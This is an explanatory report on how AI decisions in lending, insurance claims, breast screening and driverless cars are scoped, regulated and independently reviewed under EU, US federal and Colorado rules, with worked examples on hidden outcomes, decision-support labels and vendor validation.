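# How AI decisions are governed in credit scoring, insurance claims, radiology and autonomous vehicles

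## Four kinds of decision and the features that set them apart

Lenders, insurers, hospitals and operators of driverless cars use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or support decisions about people. A model estimates whether a loan applicant will repay, whether a health policy covers a treatment, whether a breast X-ray shows signs of cancer, or whether the object ahead is a bus that has stopped to let children off. The techniques range from a formula with a dozen inputs to several neural networks running at once, and laws differ on which of them count as AI. Each model is fitted to past data, and someone has to judge whether it is good enough to act on.

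Governance of these systems means the law, supervision and working practices that bear on that judgement. Its central part is assurance, which is the evidence and argument that a system is fit for a stated use, together with the checks that keep it fit. According to *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), an audit is a major part of assurance that examines what a system produces, while assurance as a whole also examines the processes behind the results.

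The stated use is the population, purpose and conditions for which the evidence holds. A scorecard that works for small online loans in Spain may fail on mortgages in Germany. The developer and the deployer share the work of assurance. The developer (the "provider" in EU law) builds or supplies the system, and the deployer uses it to make or support decisions. A bank that builds its own scorecard is both developer and deployer.

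### From input to effect

When a woman applies online for a personal loan, a model uses her income, debts and payment history to estimate the probability that she will default. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes how a lender accepts applicants whose estimate is at or below a threshold and refuses the rest. If her estimate is above the threshold, the lender's software sends a refusal within seconds. Staff sometimes intervene, for instance to refuse someone who has a good score but also a court judgment against him. An applicant who is wrongly refused loses a loan she would have repaid and may borrow elsewhere on worse terms. If the model wrongly clears an applicant, the lender loses money and the borrower has a debt she cannot repay.

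A health insurer's system starts from a medical file. Suppose a doctor orders two more weeks in a nursing facility for a patient with a broken hip, under a policy that pays only for medically necessary care. The system compares the file with the insurer's coverage criteria, or with the recoveries of earlier patients, and recommends that payment stop after one week. A nurse or doctor on the insurer's staff confirms or changes the recommendation. Wrongly stopping payment can injure the patient as well as cost her money, because she must either pay for the second week herself or go home too early.

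Motor claims are simpler. A driver uploads photographs of a dented door, an image model lists the damaged parts and estimates the repair cost, and the insurer makes an offer. An offer that is too low costs the driver only money. The error also tends to be discovered, because a garage that removes the door will find any bent frame behind it and send the insurer a higher estimate.

In breast screening, a woman without symptoms has both breasts X-rayed. The AI scores how suspicious the images look and often marks the areas that raised the score. A radiologist then reads the images with the score available and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. This is an example of human oversight, which means that people can review, override or stop a system's decisions. A false alarm leads to further imaging, perhaps a biopsy, and weeks of worry. A missed cancer keeps growing until it causes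 symptoms or the next screening finds it.

In a driverless car, nobody reviews the output before it takes effect. The UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Industry temperature check* (2022) describes how cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) feed several learned models, which classify objects, locate the car among them, plan a route and choose an action such as braking. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within the stated use. For a vehicle, the stated use includes on which roads, in what weather and at what speeds it may drive.

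On most American roads, a driverless car must stop for a stopped school bus and wait while its red lights flash. If the automated driving system (ADS) classifies the bus as an ordinary parked vehicle, the car drives around it, through the place where a child may be crossing. Waymo's driverless taxis have passed stopped school buses.

### Six features

A practice transfers if it does the same job in another sector, either unchanged or after a stated adaptation. Whether it transfers depends largely on six features of the decision.

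The time between an AI system's output and its effect limits what people can do about a mistake. A claims reviewer has days to catch one, if her employer allows them. Nobody has that long when an autonomous vehicle approaches a school bus, so people have to exercise oversight beforehand, through the car's design and limits on where it may drive, or afterwards, by taking the fleet off the road. A closely related difference is whether anyone can reverse the effect. A bank can grant a loan next week that it refused today, but a late insurance payment only settles the bill and can't make up for a week without care.

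The four kinds of decision also differ in whether and when the outcome becomes known. A known outcome is what turned out to be true, such as a default, a confirmed cancer or a crash, and someone can check a system's output against it. Without known outcomes, it is much harder to validate a system, which means testing whether it performs as needed in its stated use, including finding its limits. It is also much harder to notice drift, which is a change in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to outcomes, that makes earlier validation less reliable. A recession can cause drift in a scorecard, and a new X-ray machine can cause it in a mammography model.

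Decisions differ in how often similar cases recur. A lender that scores a hundred thousand applications has plenty of data for statistical analysis, but a fault in its scorecard affects every similar application. A self-driving car makes decisions constantly but rarely encounters any particular dangerous situation.

It also matters whether the affected person is identified and can object. The refused applicant knows about the refusal and the lender knows her name, so the lender can send reasons and hear a complaint. The child behind the bus has no file and nothing to appeal against. The clinic knows who a screened woman is, but if it has told her that all is well, she has no reason to question the result.

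The last feature is the type of harm, which can be physical or economic and can fall on individuals or groups. Groups can be harmed outside lending too. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation lists discriminatory bias among the risks in finance, and vehicles that fail to detect certain groups of people among the risks in driving.

The entries below are rough. They describe the example cases, and a mortgage or an emergency scan would need different ones.

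| Feature | Loan application | Insurance claim | Mammogram | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from output to effect | Seconds to days | Days for the health claim; minutes to days for the motor offer | Minutes to days, with a radiologist in between | A second or less |
| Can anyone reverse the effect? | Mostly | Money yes, missed care often no | A false alarm mostly, a late diagnosis no | Not after a collision |
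| When the outcome becomes known | Months or years if accepted; almost never if refused | Health: mainly on appeal. Motor: at the repair | Weeks after a recall; otherwise months or years | At once for a crash; near misses may go unrecorded |
| Number of similar decisions | Very many | Many, though medical files vary | Many, with few cancers among them | A constant stream, with each hazard rare |
| Is the person identified and able to object? | Yes | Yes | Identified, but with little occasion to object | Passengers perhaps; other road users no |
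| Harm | Economic; individuals and groups | Economic, and physical where care stops | Physical; individuals, and groups whose images the model reads badly | Physical; people nearby, and groups that it detects badly |

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so its records hold outcomes only for people whom its earlier model or its staff thought safe. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the problem to evaluation data that come from the same decision system people want to improve. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, where nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

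Lenders usually cannot tell how much difference this makes, because finding out would require lending to people they want to refuse. Kozodoi and colleagues had data from a firm that did so, Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. Of the 39,579 applicants Monedo had accepted in the usual way, 39% fell behind for at least three months in a row. The rate was 66% among 1,967 applications it had approved at random, including ones it would normally have turned down.

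The gap suggests that Monedo's selection was keeping out bad risks, but it also means that a test on accepted customers uses the wrong population. In a simulation where the same team knew every outcome, the share of bad loans that a scorecard would let through was about 1.4% in a test on past accepted applicants and about 21% in a test on a representative sample, so a lender that based its reserves on the lower figure would set aside far too little.

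One response is reject inference, which fills in guessed outcomes for refused applicants. If the lender decided only on information that the model also has, the repayment of accepted applicants is some guide to refused applicants who look the same on paper. If staff overrode the score for reasons missing from the data, it may be a bad guide, and the lender usually cannot tell from its data which situation it is in. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) uses the records of a German bank that received 9,780 applications, accepted 4,000 and had 169 defaults. It makes a stronger objection, that the data do not identify what reject inference is supposed to correct.

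More data of the same kind will not help. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows this with a small example, adapted here to lending. Suppose a lender sees repayment outcomes for only a quarter of its applicants, and half of those default. One model predicts that everyone repays, and another predicts that everyone defaults. On the lender's records, each is wrong half the time. If all the applicants whose outcomes are hidden would have repaid, the first model is wrong about one applicant in eight and the second about seven in eight. If they would all have defaulted, the figures swap. The records are the same in both cases, so a million more of them would not show which model is better.

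That example makes the extreme assumption that the hidden outcomes could be anything. Mansouri proposes stating a limit on how far the odds of default may differ between accepted and refused applicants with the same characteristics, and then computing every level of risk that fits both the records and the limit. If half of the accepted applicants with some profile default, a limit of 2 means that between a third and two-thirds of the refused applicants with that profile would have defaulted. The limit has to come from outside the records, so someone has to defend it, which seems better than leaving it unstated.

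The alternative is to obtain some of the missing outcomes, which works better when they are chosen carefully. Mansouri took loans with known repayments, hid some, and compared ways of recovering them. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes, chosen for how much ambiguity each would remove, cut the estimated ambiguity by a median of 61%, while random recovery cut it by 16%.

Insurance has a similar problem. Someone outside the original decision reviews a denied health claim mainly when the patient appeals, and patients who appeal are unlikely to be typical, so their success rate reveals little about denials overall. For example, if an insurer denies 1,000 claims, 10 patients appeal and 8 win, the number of wrongful denials could be anything from 8 to 998, even if the appeal body never makes a mistake. The insurer can investigate uncontested denials more cheaply than a lender can investigate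 rejected applications, because the medical files still exist. It can pay independent doctors to re-examine a sample, although their second opinions are weaker evidence than an outcome.

Medicine sometimes needs the same substitute. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest, where doctors' judgements about a patient's prospects can affect whether anyone observes a recovery. It proposes using ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain and, for the rest, expert judgement of what would have happened.

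Missing outcomes are less of a problem in mammography. A recalled woman has tests that mostly settle within weeks whether she has cancer, and a cancer that the radiologist missed may surface later, so many of the missing outcomes are only delayed. Vehicle crashes are easier still to observe, but when a safety driver takes the wheel during testing, nobody finds out whether the car would have braked.

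### What earlier comparisons concluded

People have compared sectors before, mostly at the level of regulators and industries rather than single decisions. The fullest attempt comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Smakman and Davies (2024), in *New rules?*, looked at how the UK regulates medicines, financial services and carbon emissions, using expert case studies that drew on 28 interviews and three roundtables. They drew six lessons for AI:

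- independent regulators with money and legal powers
- assurance methods that regulated companies do not design for themselves
- no duties to promote growth or innovation that conflict with safety
- several institutions that can check one another
- monitoring after release
- a route to redress

Outcomes can stay hidden even in a sector that is held up as a model and has an official reporting scheme. Smakman and Davies cite an estimate that about 90% of adverse drug reactions in the UK go unreported. They call their findings partial and do not claim that any of the three sectors is equivalent to AI.

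In 2022 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation studied barriers to AI assurance in finance, automated vehicles and recruitment, using roundtables, a symposium, interviews and an online survey. Lack of knowledge and skills was a high-priority barrier in all three sectors. Respondents in finance also gave high priority to uncertainty about regulation, and those in vehicles to the lack of any way to gain recognition for assurance work. Financial firms already had audit and an experienced regulator but did not know how to adapt them to AI. Vehicle firms complained that relevant standards did not exist, although many did. These findings are now dated, and the evidence behind them is thin. The survey had 41 respondents across the sectors, and the published tables are inconsistent on whether low awareness of standards was a medium or a high priority for vehicles. The survey also recorded only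 what people found difficult and did not assess what works.

*The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors* (2026), a literature review, found the same main challenges across sectors, though they were more pronounced in health and energy. It favours putting the most effort into the riskiest uses. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, found that organisations in different sectors differ most in their governance. Regulated industries such as carmaking take their rules from regulators and standards bodies, while unregulated firms have to write their own. *Learning From Other Models*, by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, warns of a risk in borrowing from other fields. Environmental and social ratings suggest that assessments with many factors and many standards may not give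 comparable results.

Only one of these comparisons grades practices by how well they would transfer to another field. In *What HEOR Can Learn From Mature AI Industries*, a poster at a 2026 health economics conference, Srivastava and Swami compared banking, insurance, aviation, financial reporting, manufacturing and clinical diagnostics on five aspects of governance. They wanted to find practices that would suit health economics and outcomes research (HEOR), the field that informs decisions about which treatments to fund. They gave high ratings to the audit trails used in finance and to the practice in banking and insurance of validating a model more strictly when more depends on it. They gave a conditional rating to human review as practised in aviation and diagnostics, because people there intervene in real time, while health economists need to look back over evidence as it changes. They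 gave a low rating to factory-style automation and statistical process control because these depend on stable, repeatable processes.

Those reasons are more useful than the grades. The abstract gives no scoring rule, so nobody can recalculate the grades, and both authors work for a consultancy in the field they are advising. But timing and stability are properties of the decision, so readers can check them elsewhere. Reviewing the evidence afterwards suits a funding decision that stands for years, but in the school bus case it can only help protect children in later incidents.

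## Deciding which systems are covered and how strictly

Before an organisation can assure its AI systems, it has to decide which ones need assurance and how much. It can do this in four steps: list the systems, record the stated use of each, check whether a rule applies, and set the level of scrutiny. The order matters because most rules depend on what a system is used for, not on the technique behind it. For example, an organisation can't tell whether credit law applies to a text-reading model until it has recorded that the model reads loan applications.

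### The list and the stated use

The list should include systems that nobody in the organisation calls AI, since some rules for models never mention AI. It should also include tools that staff have adopted on their own. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), warns that recruiters and managers may be using public chatbots without their employer's knowledge. The same can happen in insurance. A claims handler who pastes a medical file into a chatbot and asks whether the policy covers the treatment is using an unlisted system to assess the claim.

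Each inventory entry works best if it covers every step from data to outcome. For example, a scorecard, its cutoff score and the rules for staff overrides together determine who gets a loan, but a scorecard listed alone looks as if it only calculates a number.

For scoping, the stated use should also make clear what happens to the output. The example cases might read as follows, with the two kinds of insurance claim kept apart:

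- **Loan scorecard:** estimates the default risk of adults who apply online for small personal loans. Software refuses everyone above a threshold.
- **Health claims tool:** recommends a date to stop paying for nursing-facility care. A nurse or doctor on the insurer's staff confirms or changes the date.
- **Motor claims tool:** estimates repair costs from photographs of damaged cars. The insurer bases its offer on the estimate.
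- **Mammography tool:** scores screening images of women without symptoms, taken on named types of X-ray machine. A radiologist decides whether to recall the woman.
- **Driverless taxi:** performs the whole driving task on city streets within a mapped area, below a set speed and not in snow.

These descriptions are useful partly because any use they leave out counts as new. If the motor insurer starts to accept photographs of motorcycles, for example, it should go through the steps again.

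### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, and Annex I lists product laws that can also make it high-risk.

Point 5 of Annex III lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. The loan scorecard is therefore high-risk, and so is a language model that does the same job.

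The insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. That describes underwriting, where an insurer decides whether to offer cover and at what price. The entry doesn't mention claims handling, which comes later. It pairs risk assessment with pricing, so arguing that the term includes predicting how long a patient will need care seems strained.

Point 5 also covers systems that public authorities, or bodies acting for them, use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits and services, including healthcare. A public health fund's tool for ending payment may therefore be high-risk when a private insurer's identical tool is not, even though a patient sent home too early suffers the same harm in either case. Motor insurance is not in the annex.

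The mammography tool is high-risk under Annex I, which lists EU product laws. AI is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. EU medical-device law is on the list and normally requires this assessment for diagnostic software.

Annex I puts vehicle law in a separate part. That law requires type approval, meaning that an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Article 2 of the Act exempts AI in these vehicles from nearly all the Act's direct duties. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The driverless taxi developer's obligations therefore come from type approval.

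In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Device developers planning for 2028 also need to follow the revision of device law that the Commission proposed in December 2025. It would move medical devices to the part of Annex I that contains vehicles, so the AI Act's requirements would reach mammography tools mainly through later device rules.

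### Banks in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act, and the federal guidance that applies to a credit scorecard depends on whether the lender is a bank. On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a "complex" method of calculation that uses theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into numerical estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules that are not based on such theories.

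The definition thus counts a statistical scorecard as a model, but not a rule that refuses every applicant who recently went bankrupt. The word "complex" was not in the 2011 definition, so a bank might now argue that a formula with a dozen inputs is too simple to count. That argument seems weak for a formula that statisticians fitted to thousands of past loans.

How much scrutiny a model needs depends largely on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, measured by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is a matter of judgement, and the regulators generally consider a model riskier if it helps the bank manage financial risk or meet a regulatory requirement. The bank then weighs materiality together with the model's inherent risk, which comes from its complexity, assumptions and data.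 For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to identify it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

A hypothetical bank might have $20 billion of mortgages and a $5 million trial of small online loans. The mortgage model is clearly material. The bank might class the trial's scorecard as immaterial because little money is at stake, even if it refuses 10,000 people. However, the scorecard's purpose of managing credit risk is a reason to class it as material. The regulators define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, such as losses, misstatements and poor decisions by the bank. A wrongly refused applicant therefore counts only if she costs the bank money, for instance by suing. Under the EU Act, by contrast, both models are high-risk regardless of the portfolio's size.

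The regulators expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to a smaller bank that relies on many complex models. The guidance is not binding, and non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", so an examiner cannot fault a bank merely for skipping a recommended validation. A footnote preserves the regulators' power to act against violations of law or unsafe practices, such as unsafe lending, that stem from poor management of model risk.

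The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a bulletin alongside the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that also withdrew a 1997 document on how to examine credit-scoring models. None of this guidance was meant for lenders that are not banking organisations.

### A language-model agent as underwriter

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps with some independence. The regulators left them out because both are new and changing quickly.

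Suppose a bank uses a language-model agent for underwriting. The agent reads an applicant's bank statements, emails her about a gap in her income and recommends a decision. Fair-lending and credit-reporting laws still apply. SR 26-2 tells the bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management but doesn't settle what evidence should satisfy an examiner. The agent may ask two similar applicants different questions, so testing it on a fixed table of past applications would miss part of what it does. The bank must also decide for itself how much to retest if a vendor updates the underlying language model.

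In a mixed system, an agent might work out the applicant's income and pass the figure to an ordinary scorecard. The guidance covers the scorecard but not the agent. A validator who tests only the scorecard could find it accurate and miss that the agent had counted a tax refund as salary.

The exclusion matters even though the guidance is not binding, because banks use such guidance to decide what work to do. It leaves them with the least advice on the least familiar systems. According to the OCC, the regulators plan to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, but that is still some way from issuing guidance. Until they do, it is prudent to treat the agent and the scorecard as one system and validate the whole process from bank statement to decision.

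### Colorado's SB 26-189

Colorado's SB 26-189 takes a broader approach. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 law that never came into operation. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision in fields such as lending, insurance, employment and healthcare. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people. The law excludes trivial and clerical uses.

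The loan scorecard easily meets this test. PYMNTS reported in *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) that the state's adopted rules expressly include the handling of existing loans and debts, so a model that determines which late payers get a new repayment plan could also be covered.

The law mostly leaves out the other example systems. Driving is not one of the fields it covers, and it exempts federally regulated medical devices from most of its requirements. It also largely exempts organisations subject to HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, and generally treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's separate insurance law on algorithms and external consumer data. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) describes how the state widened the regulation under that insurance law in August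 2025. Because the insurance law focuses on external data, a motor claims model that uses only the customer's own photographs might get little scrutiny under either law.

The Colorado Department of Law adopted its rules for SB 26-189 in late November 2026. In Barnes & Thornburg's summary, an output may materially influence a decision if:

- the person responsible for the decision reviews it
- someone uses it to filter, organise or narrow the information considered
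- it makes the decision without meaningful human involvement

An October draft described by Mondaq (2026) framed the test as a rebuttable presumption. If the decision-maker had reviewed a score or recommendation and the decision agreed with it, the state would presume material influence unless the deployer proved that the output was only a minimal factor. The deployer could show, for example, that the decision-maker had never consulted the output or had independently analysed substantial primary evidence. These examples come from the draft, so a deployer that intends to rebut a presumption needs to work from the adopted wording.

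A lawsuit may delay or stop enforcement. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the 2024 law in federal court and can extend the case to the new one. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), dated 27 November, reports that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to seek an injunction. The state's attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that motion, though xAI may not file one. The court order, as Davis Wright Tremaine quoted it in May, shields violations from enforcement if they *occur* before those 14 days end. On that wording, a lender that breaks the law in early January might never face action for it.

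The table gives the result for each system. US states regulate insurance, so it has no single federal entry there.

| System | EU AI Act | US sector rules | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan scorecard | High-risk; duties from 2 December 2027 | SR 26-2 if the lender is a bank, as non-binding guidance | Covered |
| Health claims tool | Apparently not high-risk for a private insurer; may be for a public fund | State insurance law | Mostly left to insurance and health law |
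| Motor claims tool | Not high-risk | State insurance law | Mostly left to insurance law |
| Mammography tool | High-risk; duties from 2 August 2028, with a change proposed | Federal medical-device law | Largely exempt |
| Driverless taxi | Left to vehicle type approval | Federal vehicle-safety law and state rules | Outside the law's fields |

### When "support" settles the outcome

A tool labeled "decision support" can in effect make the decisions, so accepting the label at face value is a common scoping mistake. The health insurer's tool recommends a date for payment to stop, and a nurse has the final word. But if she has three minutes for each file and must write a justification whenever she departs from the recommendation, she may confirm nearly all of the tool's dates.

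A low override rate does not prove this, because reviewers would also rarely override an excellent tool. A better test is to have comparable reviewers decide the same files with and without the recommendation. For example, if reviewers stopped payment early in 40 of 200 files without the recommendation and in 90 with it, the recommendation would have changed at least 50 outcomes, even if the reviewers were formally responsible for the decisions. Those changes might be improvements, but the tool would still need the same scrutiny as a system that makes the decisions itself.

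Regulators draw the line between supporting a decision and making one in quite different places. Colorado's test is among the hardest to escape. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that it has no general exception for human review and that a tool with no real influence would hardly be worth using. The difficult case is an independent human review that reaches the same result as the machine. Participants at the October hearing disagreed about how to treat it, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). Some wanted the test to depend on whether the person had relied on the output. That is the right test in principle, but a matching score and decision on file don't show whether the reviewer relied on the score. A trial like the one above could at least show how often reviewers rely on the output.

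AFSA (2026), a lenders' trade association, raised a different objection. It told the department that a fixed rule, such as a bankruptcy trigger or a minimum credit score, often decides the outcome in high-volume lending, and it wanted such rules to count as evidence against material influence. This is reasonable for the bankruptcy trigger, since a lender that refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy would refuse the applicant whatever the model estimated. It is much less convincing for a minimum score, because everyone faces the same cutoff and the score determines who passes it.

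California uses a narrower test, with compliance also due from 1 January 2027. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making (Taft Stettinius & Hollister, *Reminder*, 2026). A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. If a loan officer does all this but still gives the score considerable weight, her bank's scorecard would probably fall outside California's rules but inside Colorado's.

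The EU Act exempts Annex III systems from the high-risk class if they do not materially influence decisions, for example because they only prepare a file for a human assessor. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means evaluating personal characteristics such as their economic situation by automated means. Credit scoring does this, so a lender cannot take its scorecard out of the high-risk class by adding a reviewer. In a 2023 data-protection case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

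In American medicine, whether software is regulated as a medical device depends partly on the type of data it analyses. Federal law does not count some decision-support software for health professionals as a device, provided that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for this exclusion, so the mammography tool is a device even if a radiologist carefully checks every image. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its policy for other software in January 2026. It now generally does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the remaining conditions.

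SR 26-2 has no separate category for decision support, so a statistical model that advises a loan officer still counts as a model, and the weight of its advice affects its materiality. Vehicle systems are usually classified by whether a person must supervise the driving. A system that steers and brakes while the driver has to watch the road is driver assistance, however rarely the driver intervenes. This allows the same failure as in the insurer's office. If the driver has stopped paying attention, the system is driving alone without having passed the assurance that a driverless taxi needs.

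Rules based on a tool's input or purpose are easier to apply than rules based on how people behave. Anyone can check that a tool reads X-rays or scores borrowers, but checking that a nurse exercises independent judgement requires studying her work, and the result may change when her caseload doubles. Input and purpose are still crude tests, and the EU's list of purposes omits the private insurer's claims tool. An organisation should therefore use the legal categories to identify its obligations and the with-and-without comparison to find out which of its systems determine decisions in practice.

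### Setting the level of scrutiny

The law sets a minimum level of scrutiny, and the features of each decision show where more is needed. The health claims tool needs strict scrutiny even where no statute calls it high-risk, because its mistakes can be both irreversible and hidden. The motor claims tool can have less, since garages catch many of its mistakes. The loan scorecard needs more than the bank's exposure suggests if the bank uses it to refuse many people whose outcomes nobody will see. The mammography tool can be tested strictly because its results can be checked against later diagnoses. The driverless taxi needs the most scrutiny before release.

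Two general frameworks can help an organisation do this consistently. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. "Map" covers much of the first two steps, including the system's purpose, its context and the people it may affect. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk and impact assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to control its AI. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets these requirements.

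Their main value is that an organisation can use the same process for all its AI systems. A financial group that owns a bank and a health insurer can keep one list, use one template for stated uses and make sure every system has an owner. A hospital can ask every supplier for the same documents. This would also cover systems that the laws leave out, such as the underwriting agent and the private insurer's claims tool, if the organisation chooses to include them.

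Neither framework establishes whether a law applies or how much risk is acceptable. NIST deliberately sets no risk tolerance, so two hospitals could both follow its framework and accept different rates of missed cancers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, not how well a product performs, and the organisation chooses which of its activities to include. A hospital that buys a mammography tool from a certified developer should check that the certificate covers the team that built it. Even if it does, the hospital has to find out how many cancers the tool misses among its own patients.

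## Assigning responsibility and arranging independent review

A hospital will learn how many cancers its tool misses only if someone there is responsible for finding out. For each system, an organisation needs to name who is accountable for the decisions, who can suspend the system, and who will review the work without having taken part in it. In the nursing-facility example, the insurer's head of claims might be accountable for the tool's decisions, the chief medical officer might have the power to suspend it, and an actuary who played no part in choosing it might test it. If the head of claims also had the power to suspend it, a doctor who noticed that patients were going home too early would have to persuade someone whose budget benefits from the tool.

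### Effective challenge

US bank regulators call good checking of this kind "effective challenge". In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and other agencies define it as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risks and bring about changes, from development to monitoring. The reviewers need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to force a change.

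A reviewer who lacks expertise, independence or authority is not much use. A scorecard's developer has the expertise to see that a test on accepted applicants is misleading, but also has reasons not to look for the flaw. An outside consultant may find it and report it to a manager who is free to ignore it.

The 2011 guidance used a different formula, "incentives, competence, and influence", and went into detail about separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the new guidance drops that detail. The regulators now hold that validation quality depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than on organisational structure.

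A validator's rigour can matter more than a separate reporting line. A validation department can spend months confirming that the paperwork is complete and miss an error that a sceptical colleague of the developers might find quickly. But outsiders can see a reporting line much more easily than they can judge rigour. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch date also has a reason to stop looking for errors. SR 26-2 still requires independence and treats misaligned incentives between developers and validators as a conflict of interest, so it offers little support for banks that let developers approve their own models.

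A board can judge how rigorous the reviews are by asking what the reviewers found, what they demanded and what happened next. If they have reviewed forty models and never delayed or changed one, they probably lack the standing to force changes or aren't looking closely enough. Internal audit can check this. Under SR 26-2, its role is generally to evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective, without repeating the validation.

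The regulators also accept that a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete, provided it reduces the risk in another way, such as by limiting the model's use. This is tolerable for small loans, because the bank can correct most mistakes later, but it would be a bad rule for driverless taxis, which can injure people.

### Could a hospital or a claims department do this?

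A hospital already has much of the expertise, though it may have to hire a statistician. Its radiologists can judge the images, and US law requires mammography clinics to follow up their positive results, so some outcomes are on file. To keep the review independent, the radiologist who campaigned to buy the tool should not lead it. The reviewers' standing needs more adaptation, because a hospital usually cannot change a supplier's model. They need the power to refuse the tool, restrict it to certain machines or patients, or switch it off.

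Cost is the bigger obstacle for a small hospital. A hypothetical hospital that reads 4,000 mammograms a year and pays its supplier $5 for each would spend $20,000 a year on the tool. If the first review took 20 working days and monitoring took one day a month, at $1,000 a day, the two would cost $32,000 in the first year, more than the tool itself. A hospital ten times the size would pay $200,000 for the tool but not much more than $32,000 for review and monitoring.

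The small hospital also sees too few cancers for a reliable result. At six per thousand mammograms, it sees 24 a year, so two or three more or fewer misses would change its results a lot. Eight such hospitals could pool their cases and have 192 a year. If they also shared the work on test design and statistics, perhaps 12 of the 32 days, each would pay for 21.5 days instead of 32. The pooled result could still hide a fault that affects only one hospital's X-ray machine, so each hospital would also have to check its own cases.

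Independence is the hardest part of review to arrange in a claims department. A bank loses money when its scorecard approves people who default, and loses business when it refuses people who would have repaid, so it has a financial interest in finding both mistakes. A health insurer, however, saves money on a wrongful denial unless the patient appeals or sues. Its actuaries can criticise a model, but they should not report to someone with a target for reducing payouts. The insurer also has to pay outside doctors to re-examine denied claims, whereas a bank can check its scorecard against repayments. A small insurer could share those doctors with other insurers, though it would have to protect the medical files.

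### Systems bought from a supplier

Most hospitals and many insurers buy their AI, and the supplier may withhold the code, the training data and the method. Under SR 26-2, regulators still expect a bank that buys a model on these terms to understand its design, development data and performance, have someone inside or outside the bank validate it, and compare its outputs with outcomes once it is in use. The bank should also justify and evaluate any changes made to suit its business.

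Much of this is possible without the code. A lender can run a bought scorecard on its own past applicants, and a hospital can run a mammography tool on old images for which it knows the diagnosis. Neither can work out from the results whether the supplier trained the model on some of the same cases, which would make it look better than it is. So the deployer has to ask, and it has most bargaining power before it signs. A reasonable list of demands would be:

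- a description of the people and equipment in the development data, with the dates
- the known limits and failures of the system
- a trial on the deployer's own past cases, with the right to keep the results
- notice of every update, and time to test it before it takes effect
- the right to override the system or switch it off without a penalty

A small clinic may not get all of this if it asks on its own, and might do better through a purchasing group. If a supplier refuses even a trial on past cases, that is a good reason to buy from someone else.

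A supplier's certificate cannot replace a hospital's own trial of the tool. Suppose a supplier shows that its tool finds 90% of cancers in images from two makes of X-ray machine. That result does not show how well the tool will work for patients at a hospital that uses a third make. The supplier also does not control local choices, such as the score above which a radiologist takes a second look.

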